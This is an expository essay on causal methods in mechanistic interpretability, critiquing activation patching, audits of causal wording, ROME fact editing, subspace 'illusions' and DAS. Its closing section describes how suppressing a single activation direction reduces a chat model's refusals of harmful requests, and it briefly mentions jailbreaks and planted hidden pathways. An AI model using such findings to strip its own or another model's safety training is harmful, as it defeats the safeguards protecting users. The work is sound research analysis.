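Definitions also spread through lecture slides. Two sets of university slides present mediation analysis in nearly the same words and order. One is by Atticus Geiger, who introduced the interchange intervention with Richardson and Potts, and the other is by Jet Li. Geiger's *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists Saphra and Wiegreffe's four senses of "mechanistic", cites Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001) for mediation, and then shows pictures from Vig's and Meng's papers. Li's *The Causal Approach to Mechanistic Interpretability* does the same under the same headings and gives the same four takeaways. Both reading lists misspell the surname Finlayson as "Finalyson".

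On the opening slide, Li credits Geiger, Callum McDougall and Jack Merullo with the slides Li adapted. The shared misspelling is also good evidence of a common source. But Li may not have used this particular set of Geiger's slides, since the titles differ and lecturers often give several versions of a talk.

The differences between the sets are more useful for studying drift. Li adds slides on circuits, including one that defines a circuit as "the path that a signal takes through that graph". This is a simplification, because a circuit may contain many paths. Li leaves out Geiger's slides on benchmarks and most of those on causal abstraction (a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm), but keeps the takeaways about both. Li may have covered the missing material aloud, but someone who finds the slides online will get those conclusions without the examples that led to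 them.

One ambiguity appears in both sets. The heading for Meng's experiment is "Causal Tracing (Mediation with Ablations)". The noise that Meng and colleagues add to the subject could count as an ablation, but the indirect effect they report comes from restoring a state. A student who relied on the heading could easily think the effect came from ablating that state.

### Would a better manual be enough?

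Most of the missing knowledge about patching looks relational. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda's guide described denoising two paths as sufficient to restore a behaviour, and a reader of the forum version asked whether this meant both at once or each separately. The answer was "simultaneously", since the last component needs both inputs. The two readings describe different experiments, and a single word distinguished them. Direction, normalisation, replacement value and token position are also relational, because a researcher can state each in a sentence or show it in code.

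How to choose prompts is harder to write down. The two prompts should differ only in the key detail. For the sentence about Mary and John, Nanda lists what should stay the same, including recognising English, assembling names from several tokens and expecting a name to come next. Heimersheim and Nanda's rule of thumb is to use small differences between prompts when looking for a circuit and a wide range of prompts when testing one. But a researcher still has to judge what the key detail is and whether the prompts have accidentally held part of it constant.

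Collins gives a reason why more rules might not help here. Someone who tries to write down all the rules for using the symbol $x$ in algebra ends up with something like a list of every past use, and no such list can settle the next one. A collection of good prompt pairs could have the same limitation. The meaning of "circuit" may also be hard to capture in rules. Nanda admits to having no great definition and instead offers to "gesture at the thorns", asking for example whether 26 neurons that each promote words starting with a different capital letter are one circuit or 26. However, researchers may not have settled what they mean by the term yet, which would be a gap in the theory rather than knowledge that experts have but cannot express.

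A fair test would give newcomers only the written material, have them run a patching experiment and compare their choices with those of experienced researchers. Something like this happened naturally with the lasers, and the outcome was obvious because a badly built laser does not work. Patching has no such check, because the code can still produce a neat grid of numbers if a user swaps the runs, misaligns the tokens or forgets the baseline. Someone who learned the method badly could therefore publish results without finding out, so widespread successful use of these libraries is weak evidence that the instructions are complete.

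It is also hard to show that any particular tutorial caused a later misuse. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* and *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* define patching only in the direction that TransformerLens uses by default. Their definitions could have come from the library, but Meng and colleagues patched in the same direction in 2022, and no link to the library is documented. Tan and colleagues' wording resembles that of graphpatch, but this is no evidence that they read it. There is also no documented case of a researcher taking "necessary" from the tutorial that misuses it.

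Kaiser could trace the diagrams from person to person because students thanked their teachers in their dissertations. Interpretability researchers often publish their code, which would make a similar study possible. Someone could find the experiments that call TransformerLens' patching functions, check which prompt each script passes as `corrupted_tokens`, and compare that with the patching direction described in the paper.

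## Audits of causal language in interpretability papers

Two audits from 2026 examined how interpretability papers word their causal claims, using the papers rather than experiment code. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compared the strength of 186 claims with the strength of the methods behind them. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu looked for the assumptions that would make a causal claim follow from its evidence. Both audits' headline figures depend on classification rules that a reader could reasonably dispute.

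### Pearl's ladder

Joshi and colleagues measured claims against Pearl's causal hierarchy, often called the ladder of causation. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl names its levels association, intervention and counterfactual. For the drug in the earlier examples, they correspond to these questions:

| Rung | Question about the drug |
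|---|---|
| 1. Association | Do patients who take the drug recover more often than those who don't? |
| 2. Intervention | Would more patients recover if we gave everyone the drug? |
| 3. Counterfactual | This patient took the drug and recovered. Would the same patient have recovered without it? |

Pearl's rule is that we can answer a question only with information from its own rung or a higher one. For example, suppose that in a randomised trial half the patients recover with the drug and half recover without it. The drug might have no effect on anyone, or it might cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. The trial results would be the same in both cases, but a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug only in the first. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts a 2022 proof by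 Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine interventional or counterfactual quantities.

### Coding "encodes", "mediates" and "the circuit"

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding for Joshi and colleagues, who defined the rungs and reviewed worked examples. It read 50 papers from 2021 to 2026, extracted the claims word for word, and gave each claim one rung for its method and one for its wording. The score was

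$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{claim rung} - \text{method rung}),$$

so a paper gets no credit for claiming less than it has shown.

Probing, which trains a classifier to read some property from a model's activations, counts as rung 1. Patching, ablation and steering count as rung 2, and causal scrubbing and tests of necessity as rung 3. The codebook sorts the wording of claims like this:

| Rung | Typical wording |
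|---|---|
| 1 | "correlates with", "is decodable from", "activates on" |
| 2 | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3 | "encodes", "represents", "stores", "computes", "the circuit" |

If researchers train a probe to detect plural nouns and write that the model "encodes" number, the gap is 2. If they patch some attention heads and call them "the circuit", the gap is 1.

One claim came from a conceptual analysis and had no method rung, which left 185. Of these, 86 had no gap, 76 (41.1%) had a gap of one rung and 23 (12.4%) had a gap of two. In total, 53.5% could be read as claiming more than the method supports (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). A two-rung gap is possible only for a rung 1 method, which is purely observational, and only 36 claims relied on one. Nearly two-thirds of those 36 therefore used wording from the top rung.

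The rate also varied with the type of paper:

| Type of paper | Papers | Average share of claims with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 16 | 64% |
| Knowledge localisation | 3 | 50% |
| Other | 19 | 47% |
| Evaluation or benchmark | 5 | 45% |
| Applied or production | 7 | 35% |

Most of these groups are too small to compare in detail. Lack of space in abstracts does not seem to explain the gaps, because the rate was nearly the same in abstracts (53.3%, 72 of 135 claims) as elsewhere (52.9%, 27 of 51).

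Joshi and colleagues named only two of the audited papers, both as examples of careful wording. One is a 2026 paper by János Kramár and colleagues on probes that monitor a deployed model. It reports that the probes "fail to generalise", which describes the probes' performance without implying anything about what the model does internally.

An experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why a successful probe may not justify saying that a model "encodes" something. The title refers to a study in which standard statistics found apparent brain activity in a dead fish. The researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of the language model BERT. The probes did better than chance at every layer. The researchers then repeated the experiment on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and probes on the trained model did not do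 significantly better at any layer. Sentiment could be decoded from the trained model's activations, but this doesn't show that training had taught BERT to represent sentiment, which is how a reader might understand "encodes".

### How firm the 53.5% is

Joshi and colleagues tested their figure in several ways. Twelve of the 99 gaps came only from conventional phrasing, such as calling whatever circuit the researchers had found "the circuit". Counting those claims as having no gap lowers the rate to 47.0%.

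The coding procedure made more difference. The main coding took place in an interactive session with human oversight and repeated refinement. When the same model coded the same claims through a fixed pipeline, with one standard prompt per claim, the rate was 41.9%. Across the seven models that coded every claim this way, the rate ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Joshi and colleagues call 47–54% the robust conclusion, but that range reflects only different treatments of conventional phrasing, so about one-third to two-thirds is a fairer summary.

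Agreement between the seven models was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the claim's wording. The wording score fell below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance, and all seven models agreed on the wording of only 34.4% of claims. Because the models used the same codebook and examples, even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the rules were right. In the human check of 43 claims from 12 papers, most of the errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared, but in two cases the method was misclassified because the coding had missed an intervention.

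Hedges did not lower a score. "May encode" counted as "encodes" because Joshi and colleagues wanted to measure what a hurried reader might take away. This rule probably had little effect on the total, since the coder's notes mention an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims. Qualifications elsewhere in the paper didn't lower a score either. A claim about "the circuit" in the abstract still counted as having a gap even if the discussion section included a caveat that other circuits might exist. Nobody counted how often this happened.

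The audit therefore measures ambiguity, not error, and it warns against citing the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are unreliable. One of its worked examples is a study that several groups had replicated, but whose wording still showed gaps. It also notes that many researchers use "encodes" informally to mean "is decodable from". That could be a legitimate local definition in a paper that states it, but a reader who sees only the word cannot tell that this is the intended meaning.

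### Where the coding scheme contradicts itself

The audit classifies "encodes" inconsistently. The codebook puts the word on rung 3, but a checklist for authors at the end of the same paper lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, which is rung 1. Under the checklist, a probing paper that uses "encodes" has no gap, so the count of two-rung gaps could fall sharply. Interchange interventions are also classified inconsistently, as rung 2 in the codebook and as counterfactual evidence, which is rung 3, in the checklist. These are errors, since both documents are meant to apply the same ladder, but nothing in the paper shows which version is correct.

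The phrase "the circuit" can imply that a circuit is unique when a paper has shown only that it exists. In another appendix, Joshi and colleagues explain that such a claim is *not* a mismatch of rungs, because the evidence may be of the right kind and still leave other circuits possible. The codebook nevertheless scores the claim as one rung too high.

The audit puts "mediates" on rung 2, although Pearl's natural indirect effect (NIE) belongs on rung 3 because it requires a combination of treatment and mediator that no trial can observe. Patching makes that combination easy to produce in a network, so rung 2 is sensible for the word in this field. But the same argument applies to other claims that the audit treats as counterfactual, such as the claim that ablating a component would have changed the output on a particular prompt. Anyone with the weights can run that prompt with and without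 the ablation, just as Vig and colleagues compared "nurse" with "man" in the same sentence. As *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) notes, a fully specified structural causal model supports counterfactual reasoning, and a network with known weights is such a model.

Joshi and colleagues say in their abstract that counterfactual claims remain "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. This is too strong for claims about setting a known activation to a known value. It is much more reasonable for claims about a concept such as honesty, because nobody can be sure which activations to change to alter only that concept. The paper lists how patching relates to counterfactuals in transformers as an open question.

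The codebook's table of claim words labels rung 3 "mechanistic" instead of "counterfactual", and the new label describes its contents better. The rung combines claims about meaning ("represents"), uniqueness ("the circuit") and necessity. Each requires different evidence, so a gap of one rung suggests that some evidence is missing but not which kind.

### What Lin and Liu counted

Lin and Liu first audited ten papers, chosen to cover circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One coder consulted the main texts and recorded whether each paper had a section on its identification assumptions, the conditions under which its causal claim would follow from its results. None had such a section, but six discussed these assumptions in part. The other four did not state any.

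The coder also looked for what Lin and Liu call "validation metric substitution". A paper does this when it offers a score, such as a circuit's faithfulness or the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions that connect the score to the claim. Five papers did this fully and three partly. The other two studied how such scores can mislead.

Two people then independently coded 30 papers. None had a dedicated section, and the coders found substitution in 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders' agreement on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.43 for substitution and only 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. When another person did a later recoding, agreement with the settled codes fell to 0.25 for substitution and 0.08 for disclosure.

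The more basic problem with the larger audit is that its coders saw only the title, abstract, venue, year and research area of each paper. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they did not recode the full texts, and they describe the exercise as an audit of what readers see first. Yet a caption in their paper states that 0 of 30 papers "contain a dedicated identification-assumptions section", which is a claim about the full texts. Abstracts don't have sections, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed whatever the full papers contained. Lin and Liu also argue that the low agreement between coders doesn't threaten this result, which is true only because the coders had almost no way to reach any other answer. Presenting a finding about abstracts as a finding about papers is an error closely related to the identity slippage that Sarvet and colleagues found in medical research.

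The figure of 19 to 26 has a milder form of the same weakness. Abstracts often report a score and a causal conclusion but rarely have room to list assumptions. The rate of full substitution was 63% to 87% in the abstracts and 50% in the ten papers whose main texts the coder consulted. The samples are too small and too different to compare properly, but the lower rate in the ten papers is what we would expect if abstracts exaggerate the problem.

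The ten papers are therefore the only real evidence about dedicated sections. Even if Lin and Liu had drawn them at random, they would have had about a 6% chance of finding no such section in a field where a quarter of papers had one. The finding is still believable, since this kind of section is not a convention in machine learning. But its absence is partly a matter of format, because readers can learn a good deal about a paper's assumptions without a heading for them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, for example, define a hypothesis as a claim that certain paths mediate between input and output on a stated distribution. They also separate the question of where a behaviour is located from the question of what those parts compute.

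### Checking the audit against an audited paper

Lin and Liu misdescribe their main example, the circuit for sentences about Mary and John. They write that Wang and colleagues "patched 10 attention heads". Wang and colleagues tested every head in the model and found a circuit of 26, a number they give in their abstract.

Lin and Liu make a more serious error about parallel pathways. They say that Wang and colleagues "never engaged" with the possibility that other routes through the model do the same job, but Wang's paper devotes a subsection to the backup heads, and Wang's team designed the completeness criterion to detect parallel circuits.

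Lin and Liu might have meant a narrower problem that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised later. A patch can itself activate a route that is normally idle, and the patched activation then appears to matter for the wrong reason. But backup heads also become active because of an intervention, so "never engaged" is wrong on this reading too. In their own results table, Lin and Liu credit the paper with a partial discussion of its assumptions.

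The same table lists Wang's paper as having no falsifiability test. But Wang's team searched for the knockouts most likely to show that their circuit was incomplete, which is a falsifiability test by any ordinary standard, and the circuit failed it. Correcting this entry would raise the number of papers with such a test from zero to at least one of the ten.

Lin and Liu make other slips. They write that Makelov's team assumed the patched subspace was the only cause of the effect, although their own introduction credits the same team with showing that it might not be. Their reference list gives Alexandre Variengien the first name Anna. These slips don't refute the argument that researchers should state their assumptions, but they are a reason to check individual codes before citing them.

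### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu summarise their case as "Validation is not identification". A small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows what is right about this claim. A network has an input $x$ that is 0 or 1, two components that copy it, $A = x$ and $B = x$, and an output $Y$ that is 1 if either component is 1. We score a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and comparing its output with the full network's.

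| | Matches the network on both inputs | Output at $x = 0$ with $A$ forced to 1 | Output at $x = 0$ with $B$ forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | – | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with $A$ only | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with $B$ only | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | yes | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits have perfect faithfulness, so we cannot use that score to determine which one describes the network. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because $A$ alone and $B$ alone are equally small. When we force each component to 1, only the circuit with both components passes every test. Adding interventions can never increase the number of circuits that fit perfectly, but it may still leave more than one. We knew in advance which interventions would separate these circuits, but finding such interventions in a large network is an unsolved problem.

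### Does "identification" fit a network?

In medicine, researchers need assumptions to identify an effect because they never see the same patient both treated and untreated. Lin and Liu cite two assumptions from econometrics. The first is that treating one person doesn't affect another's outcome, and the second is that treatment is unrelated to potential outcomes among people with the same observed characteristics. Both hold by design in a network with fixed weights, because running one prompt doesn't change the result of another and the experimenter can run every prompt with and without the intervention.

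We can therefore compute the effect of a patch. In the toy model from earlier sections, setting $A$ to 0 when $x = 1$ lowers the output by 9, and we need no assumption about confounding to establish this. We still have to estimate the average effect over all prompts of some kind from a sample, but that is an ordinary sampling problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise treats the quantity that mediation analysis measures in a network as identifiable, because the model and the intervention are fully specified. However, it treats the claim that a component with a large effect is the *locus* of a mechanism as not identifiable, because several pathways may each be enough to produce the behaviour.

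Lin and Liu obscure this difference when they write that high validation scores do not establish that a mechanism is "the cause rather than a correlate". That is a fair warning about probes, but if patching a component changes the output, the component is a cause of the output under that patch. Patching does not settle whether there are other causes, whether the patch put the network in an unusual state, or what the component represents. The assumptions they list for patching, such as that the circuit includes every causal pathway, concern questions of this kind. Many of these assumptions can also be tested experimentally, as in Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which is unusual for identification assumptions in economics.

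Other researchers have redefined the word openly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) say that they borrow "identifiability" from statistics by analogy. Their local definition, which is legitimate, is that only one explanation meets a fixed set of standards. To test whether explanations are unique in this sense, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

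"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings. The paper also starts from two candidate algorithms and looks for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. The number of explanations grew with larger hidden layers. It fell when networks were trained to compute several functions at once, but multiple explanations remained.

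These networks are tiny, and a circuit only had to give the right answers on its own to count as valid, so the counts do not apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Likewise, in the network where $Y$ is 1 if either $A$ or $B$ is 1, the circuit with only $A$ correctly predicts the output for every input. But if an engineer relied on this circuit and disabled $A$ to stop the behaviour, $B$ would still produce it.

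## Safety claims that depended on the wording

Researchers have claimed that a language model stores facts in particular layers, that a learned direction in its activations carries a concept, and that a single direction mediates its refusals. These well-known claims make it easy to mistake one source of a behaviour for the only one. They matter to anyone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model or check what its safety training has done. In each case, researchers measured the effect of an intervention and described it with a verb that can mean more than they measured.

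### Where a model stores a fact

Meng and colleagues open their paper with the question "Where does a large language model store its facts?" They conclude that MLPs in the middle layers play an important part in "storing factual associations". Their first evidence came from causal tracing. Restoring clean MLP outputs at the last token of the subject raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention.

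Tracing measures activations, which differ from prompt to prompt. A claim about storage concerns the weights, which stay the same. Meng and colleagues recognised this difference, presented storage in the middle MLPs as a hypothesis, and tested it with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the MLP's second matrix $W$ as a lookup table. A vector $k$ stands for the subject, say the Space Needle, and $Wk$ is what the MLP adds to the residual stream in response. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a vector $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris" and replaces $W$ with

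$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,b^\top}{b^\top k},$$

where the choice of $b$ limits the damage to other facts. Multiplying by $k$ gives $\hat W k = v$, as intended. In a test with 10,000 statements, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after an edit. Meng and colleagues had said that inserting facts in a general but well-targeted way "would demonstrate fine-grained understanding of the association-storage mechanisms".

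But the equation gives $\hat W k = v$ for any $W$, including one that stored no information about the Space Needle. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can supply a fact, but not whether it supplied that fact before the edit.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where editing works. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers, then tried editing it at each of nine layers. Their measure of success, the rewrite score, is the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that an edit achieves:

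$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.75.

ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. Yet tracing placed many facts well outside the layers that ROME and its successor usually edit. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see what predicts the rewrite score:

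| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures alone would be fairly weak evidence, because when almost every edit succeeds, there is little variation left for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and tasks, in which the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. Adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2%. One of the tasks was to erase a fact, for example by lowering the probability of "Spain" after "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". Another used the same noisy inputs as tracing. Tracing was most informative there, but always editing an early-to-middle layer would still have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

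Meng's paper already contains part of a reply, the conjecture that a fact "could be equivalently stored in any one of the middle MLP layers". If so, an edit could work at one middle layer even if the model normally used another. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar, that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Either idea would explain why the edits succeed, but a successful edit would then no longer be evidence of where the fact was stored.

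Hase and colleagues accept that tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, but conclude that this is a different question from the one editing answers. They are not consistent about this. In one heading, they ask why editing works at layers where the fact "is not actually stored", which takes the tracing result as proof of storage. "Stored at layer 6" is therefore ambiguous even in their critique of it. It could mean that restoring the activations there brings back the answer, that the weights there hold the information, or that those weights are the best ones to change. Hase and colleagues showed that where restoring activations brings back the answer is a poor guide to which weights to change. Neither paper directly measured whether the weights hold the information.

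Hase and colleagues studied short factual statements in two models, the larger of which was GPT-J. They mention dangerous knowledge only as something a malicious editor might insert, so any other conclusion about it is an inference from their results. The inference is reasonable in one respect. If a developer claims that a model stored its knowledge of a pathogen in certain layers and that editing those layers removed it, having chosen the layers by tracing does little to support the claim. Hase and colleagues also suspect that an edit at one layer can override information from others. The model could then stop giving an answer while still holding the information behind it, and a score based on that answer's probability would not reveal this. But a laboratory procedure with many steps isn't a fact of the form "X is in Y", and the results do not show that removing such knowledge is impossible.

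### A pathway that is normally silent

Researchers often expect a model to represent a concept as a direction in its activations, spread over many neurons. They can patch one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, $h$ the activation in the run they alter and $h'$ the activation from the other run, the patched activation is

$$h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

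Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction $v$ by training it until patches along it change the output as a hypothesis predicts. Its developers say such interventions "can reveal previously overlooked aspects of the causal structure of networks". A stronger reading of this claim is that a direction with the right effect must be the one the model uses.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a counterexample with three hidden values. For an input $x$, the network computes $h = (x, 0, x)$ and then the output

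$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

Suppose we run it on $x = 1$ and patch in activations from $x = 5$.

| What we patch | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The network sends its signal through $h_3$, so patching $h_3$ changes the output to 5. Patching along $v$ also changes the output to 5, but leaves $h_3$ unchanged. The two runs differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so this patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$. The value $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while $h_2$ can affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 for every input. Since $v$ combines them, the variation in $h_1$ causes the patch to make $h_2$ nonzero.

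Ablation doesn't expose the problem either. Removing the part of the activation along $v$ from the ordinary run changes the hidden values to $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$ and drops the output to 0. So $v$ looks both sufficient and necessary by the usual tests, although the unaltered network never sends a signal through $h_2$.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, using prompts about Mary and John. They trained two directions to carry the information about which name comes first, one in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and the other in the residual stream after that layer. Wang's team had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. It reduces 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its hidden dimensions are disconnected, as $h_1$ is. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed, and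 how often the model then chose the wrong name.

| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
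| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the residual stream, the "disconnected" part of a direction is the part that the three name-writing heads cannot read. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model. Makelov and colleagues also found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They call the MLP direction an "interpretability illusion" and the residual-stream direction a success.

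They also offer an explanation for Hase's result. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that intervention has almost no effect without its disconnected part. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. They don't consider this a flaw in the edit, which is meant to change the model. In their view, the illusion is inferring from the edit's success that the layer stored the fact.

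### Illusion or discovery?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusions" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and call these cases "simply discoveries about distributed representations". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation can have a disconnected part too.

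Their first argument uses the same three-value network. They take the direction of $h_3$, which carries the input, and remove its disconnected part as Makelov's test requires. The patch then raises the output to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

This calculation is flawed because it omits a step. Removing part of a vector shortens it, and Makelov and colleagues rescale the remainder to length 1 before patching. A footnote in the reply wrongly claims that rescaling would make the result worse. In this network, rescaling restores the full output of 5, but it does the same for the supposedly illusory direction $v$. Both directions pass the rescaled test because a network's single output depends on the hidden values along only one direction, and the test always ends up using that direction. The toy network therefore doesn't show that the test works either. Makelov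 and colleagues had conceded that the distinction between meaningful and illusory directions is artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden values makes $v$ the meaningful direction.

Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the experiments on real models. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 70% for a patch in the residual stream, and they got about the same MLP figure themselves. They interpret the low figure as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also object to measuring success by the logit difference, because a patch that lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing the model's behaviour.

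That example is correct but extreme. The logit difference on these prompts averages about 3.5, which corresponds to odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1, which is a considerable effect for one of several contributing components in a circuit. The objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in that experiment on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction may just make the model return the other prompt's answer, and would probably not work for other facts.

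The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Wu and colleagues expect such directions to be common in MLPs. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no general definition of a true explanation. They also admit that the MLP might really contain two signals about the names that cancel out, but they think this unlikely, partly because a working direction exists even with random weights. The word "illusion" implies that a direction does not explain a network's computation if it works only by producing activations that no input produces. The word "discovery" implies that it can, and the two sides still disagree on this point.

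*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that when an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. In the three-value network, $h_3$ contributes 4, $v$ contributes 4, and the remaining direction, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, contributes −4, for a total of 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together push the output in the opposite direction. On one published benchmark, the median DAS score was two to three times the score for patching the whole activation. Most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the DAS training objective, so that it targeted the effect of replacing the whole input. By their standard, even Makelov's successful direction is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole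 residual stream.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so any intervention that used them succeeded by the wrong route. Some of these pathways produced unusual activity in single neurons when used. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", pathways of this kind supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on such unusual activity. The figure was about 30% for one grammar task in a Qwen model, but only after Liu and Chen had barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. Their detector works poorly when every neuron stays within its normal range. DAS readily uses any dormant pathway it can find, but nobody knows how often ordinary models contain pathways it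 can use.

So far, the documented effect has been on how researchers run experiments. Makelov and colleagues recommended searching in the residual stream, where a patch cannot bypass the model's main route, and checking results by other means. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites this advice and defends its experiments partly by saying they followed it.

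Restatements of the case have been less careful. Lin and Liu say that Wang's circuit paper did not state its assumptions, then that Makelov's team "diagnosed one such failure mode" a year later. This wording could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the illusion undermined Wang's circuit. Makelov's team relied on that circuit when they chose to look for an illusion in the layer 8 MLP, because Wang's team had found no significant contribution from it.

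### "Mediated by a single direction"

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues computed one direction for each model from the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Suppressing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, and strengthening it made models refuse harmless ones. They describe the direction as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

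Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example to show which claims different kinds of evidence can support. A jailbreak here is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

| Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do the activations predict refusal? | Someone can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
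| Does changing the activations change refusal? | The intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the result holds for new jailbreaks |
| Would a certain change have caused a refusal on one jailbroken prompt? | It would have, on that run | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

Arditi's experiments answer the second question. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless wrongly cite the paper among works that describe "purely associational evidence" in stronger terms. The paper's evidence comes from interventions, and later in the same article they credit it with showing that steering can induce refusal.

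"Mediated" adds a claim about how a request normally leads to refusal. In Pearl's sense, the cause would be a change from a harmless request to a harmful one. To measure the natural indirect effect (NIE), we would keep the harmless request but set the activation along the direction to its value on a matching harmful request. Strengthening the direction by the average difference between the two kinds of request roughly approximates this. Suppressing the direction does not, because the resulting activation may not match any real request. "Mediated" is defensible in the looser sense it has acquired in interpretability, but it is ambiguous without that context. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, use similar interventions and say their purpose is to test whether the directions are relevant, "rather than to establish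 causal mediation".

Tests of necessity and sufficiency can't establish that a "single" direction controls refusal. In Makelov's three-value network, the direction of $h_3$ and the direction $v$ are at right angles, yet each passes both tests. This example doesn't show that the refusal direction works through a dormant pathway. That objection applies much less to the refusal direction than to a DAS direction, because Arditi and colleagues calculated it from averages and did not train it to have the largest possible effect. Other directions might still control refusal too.

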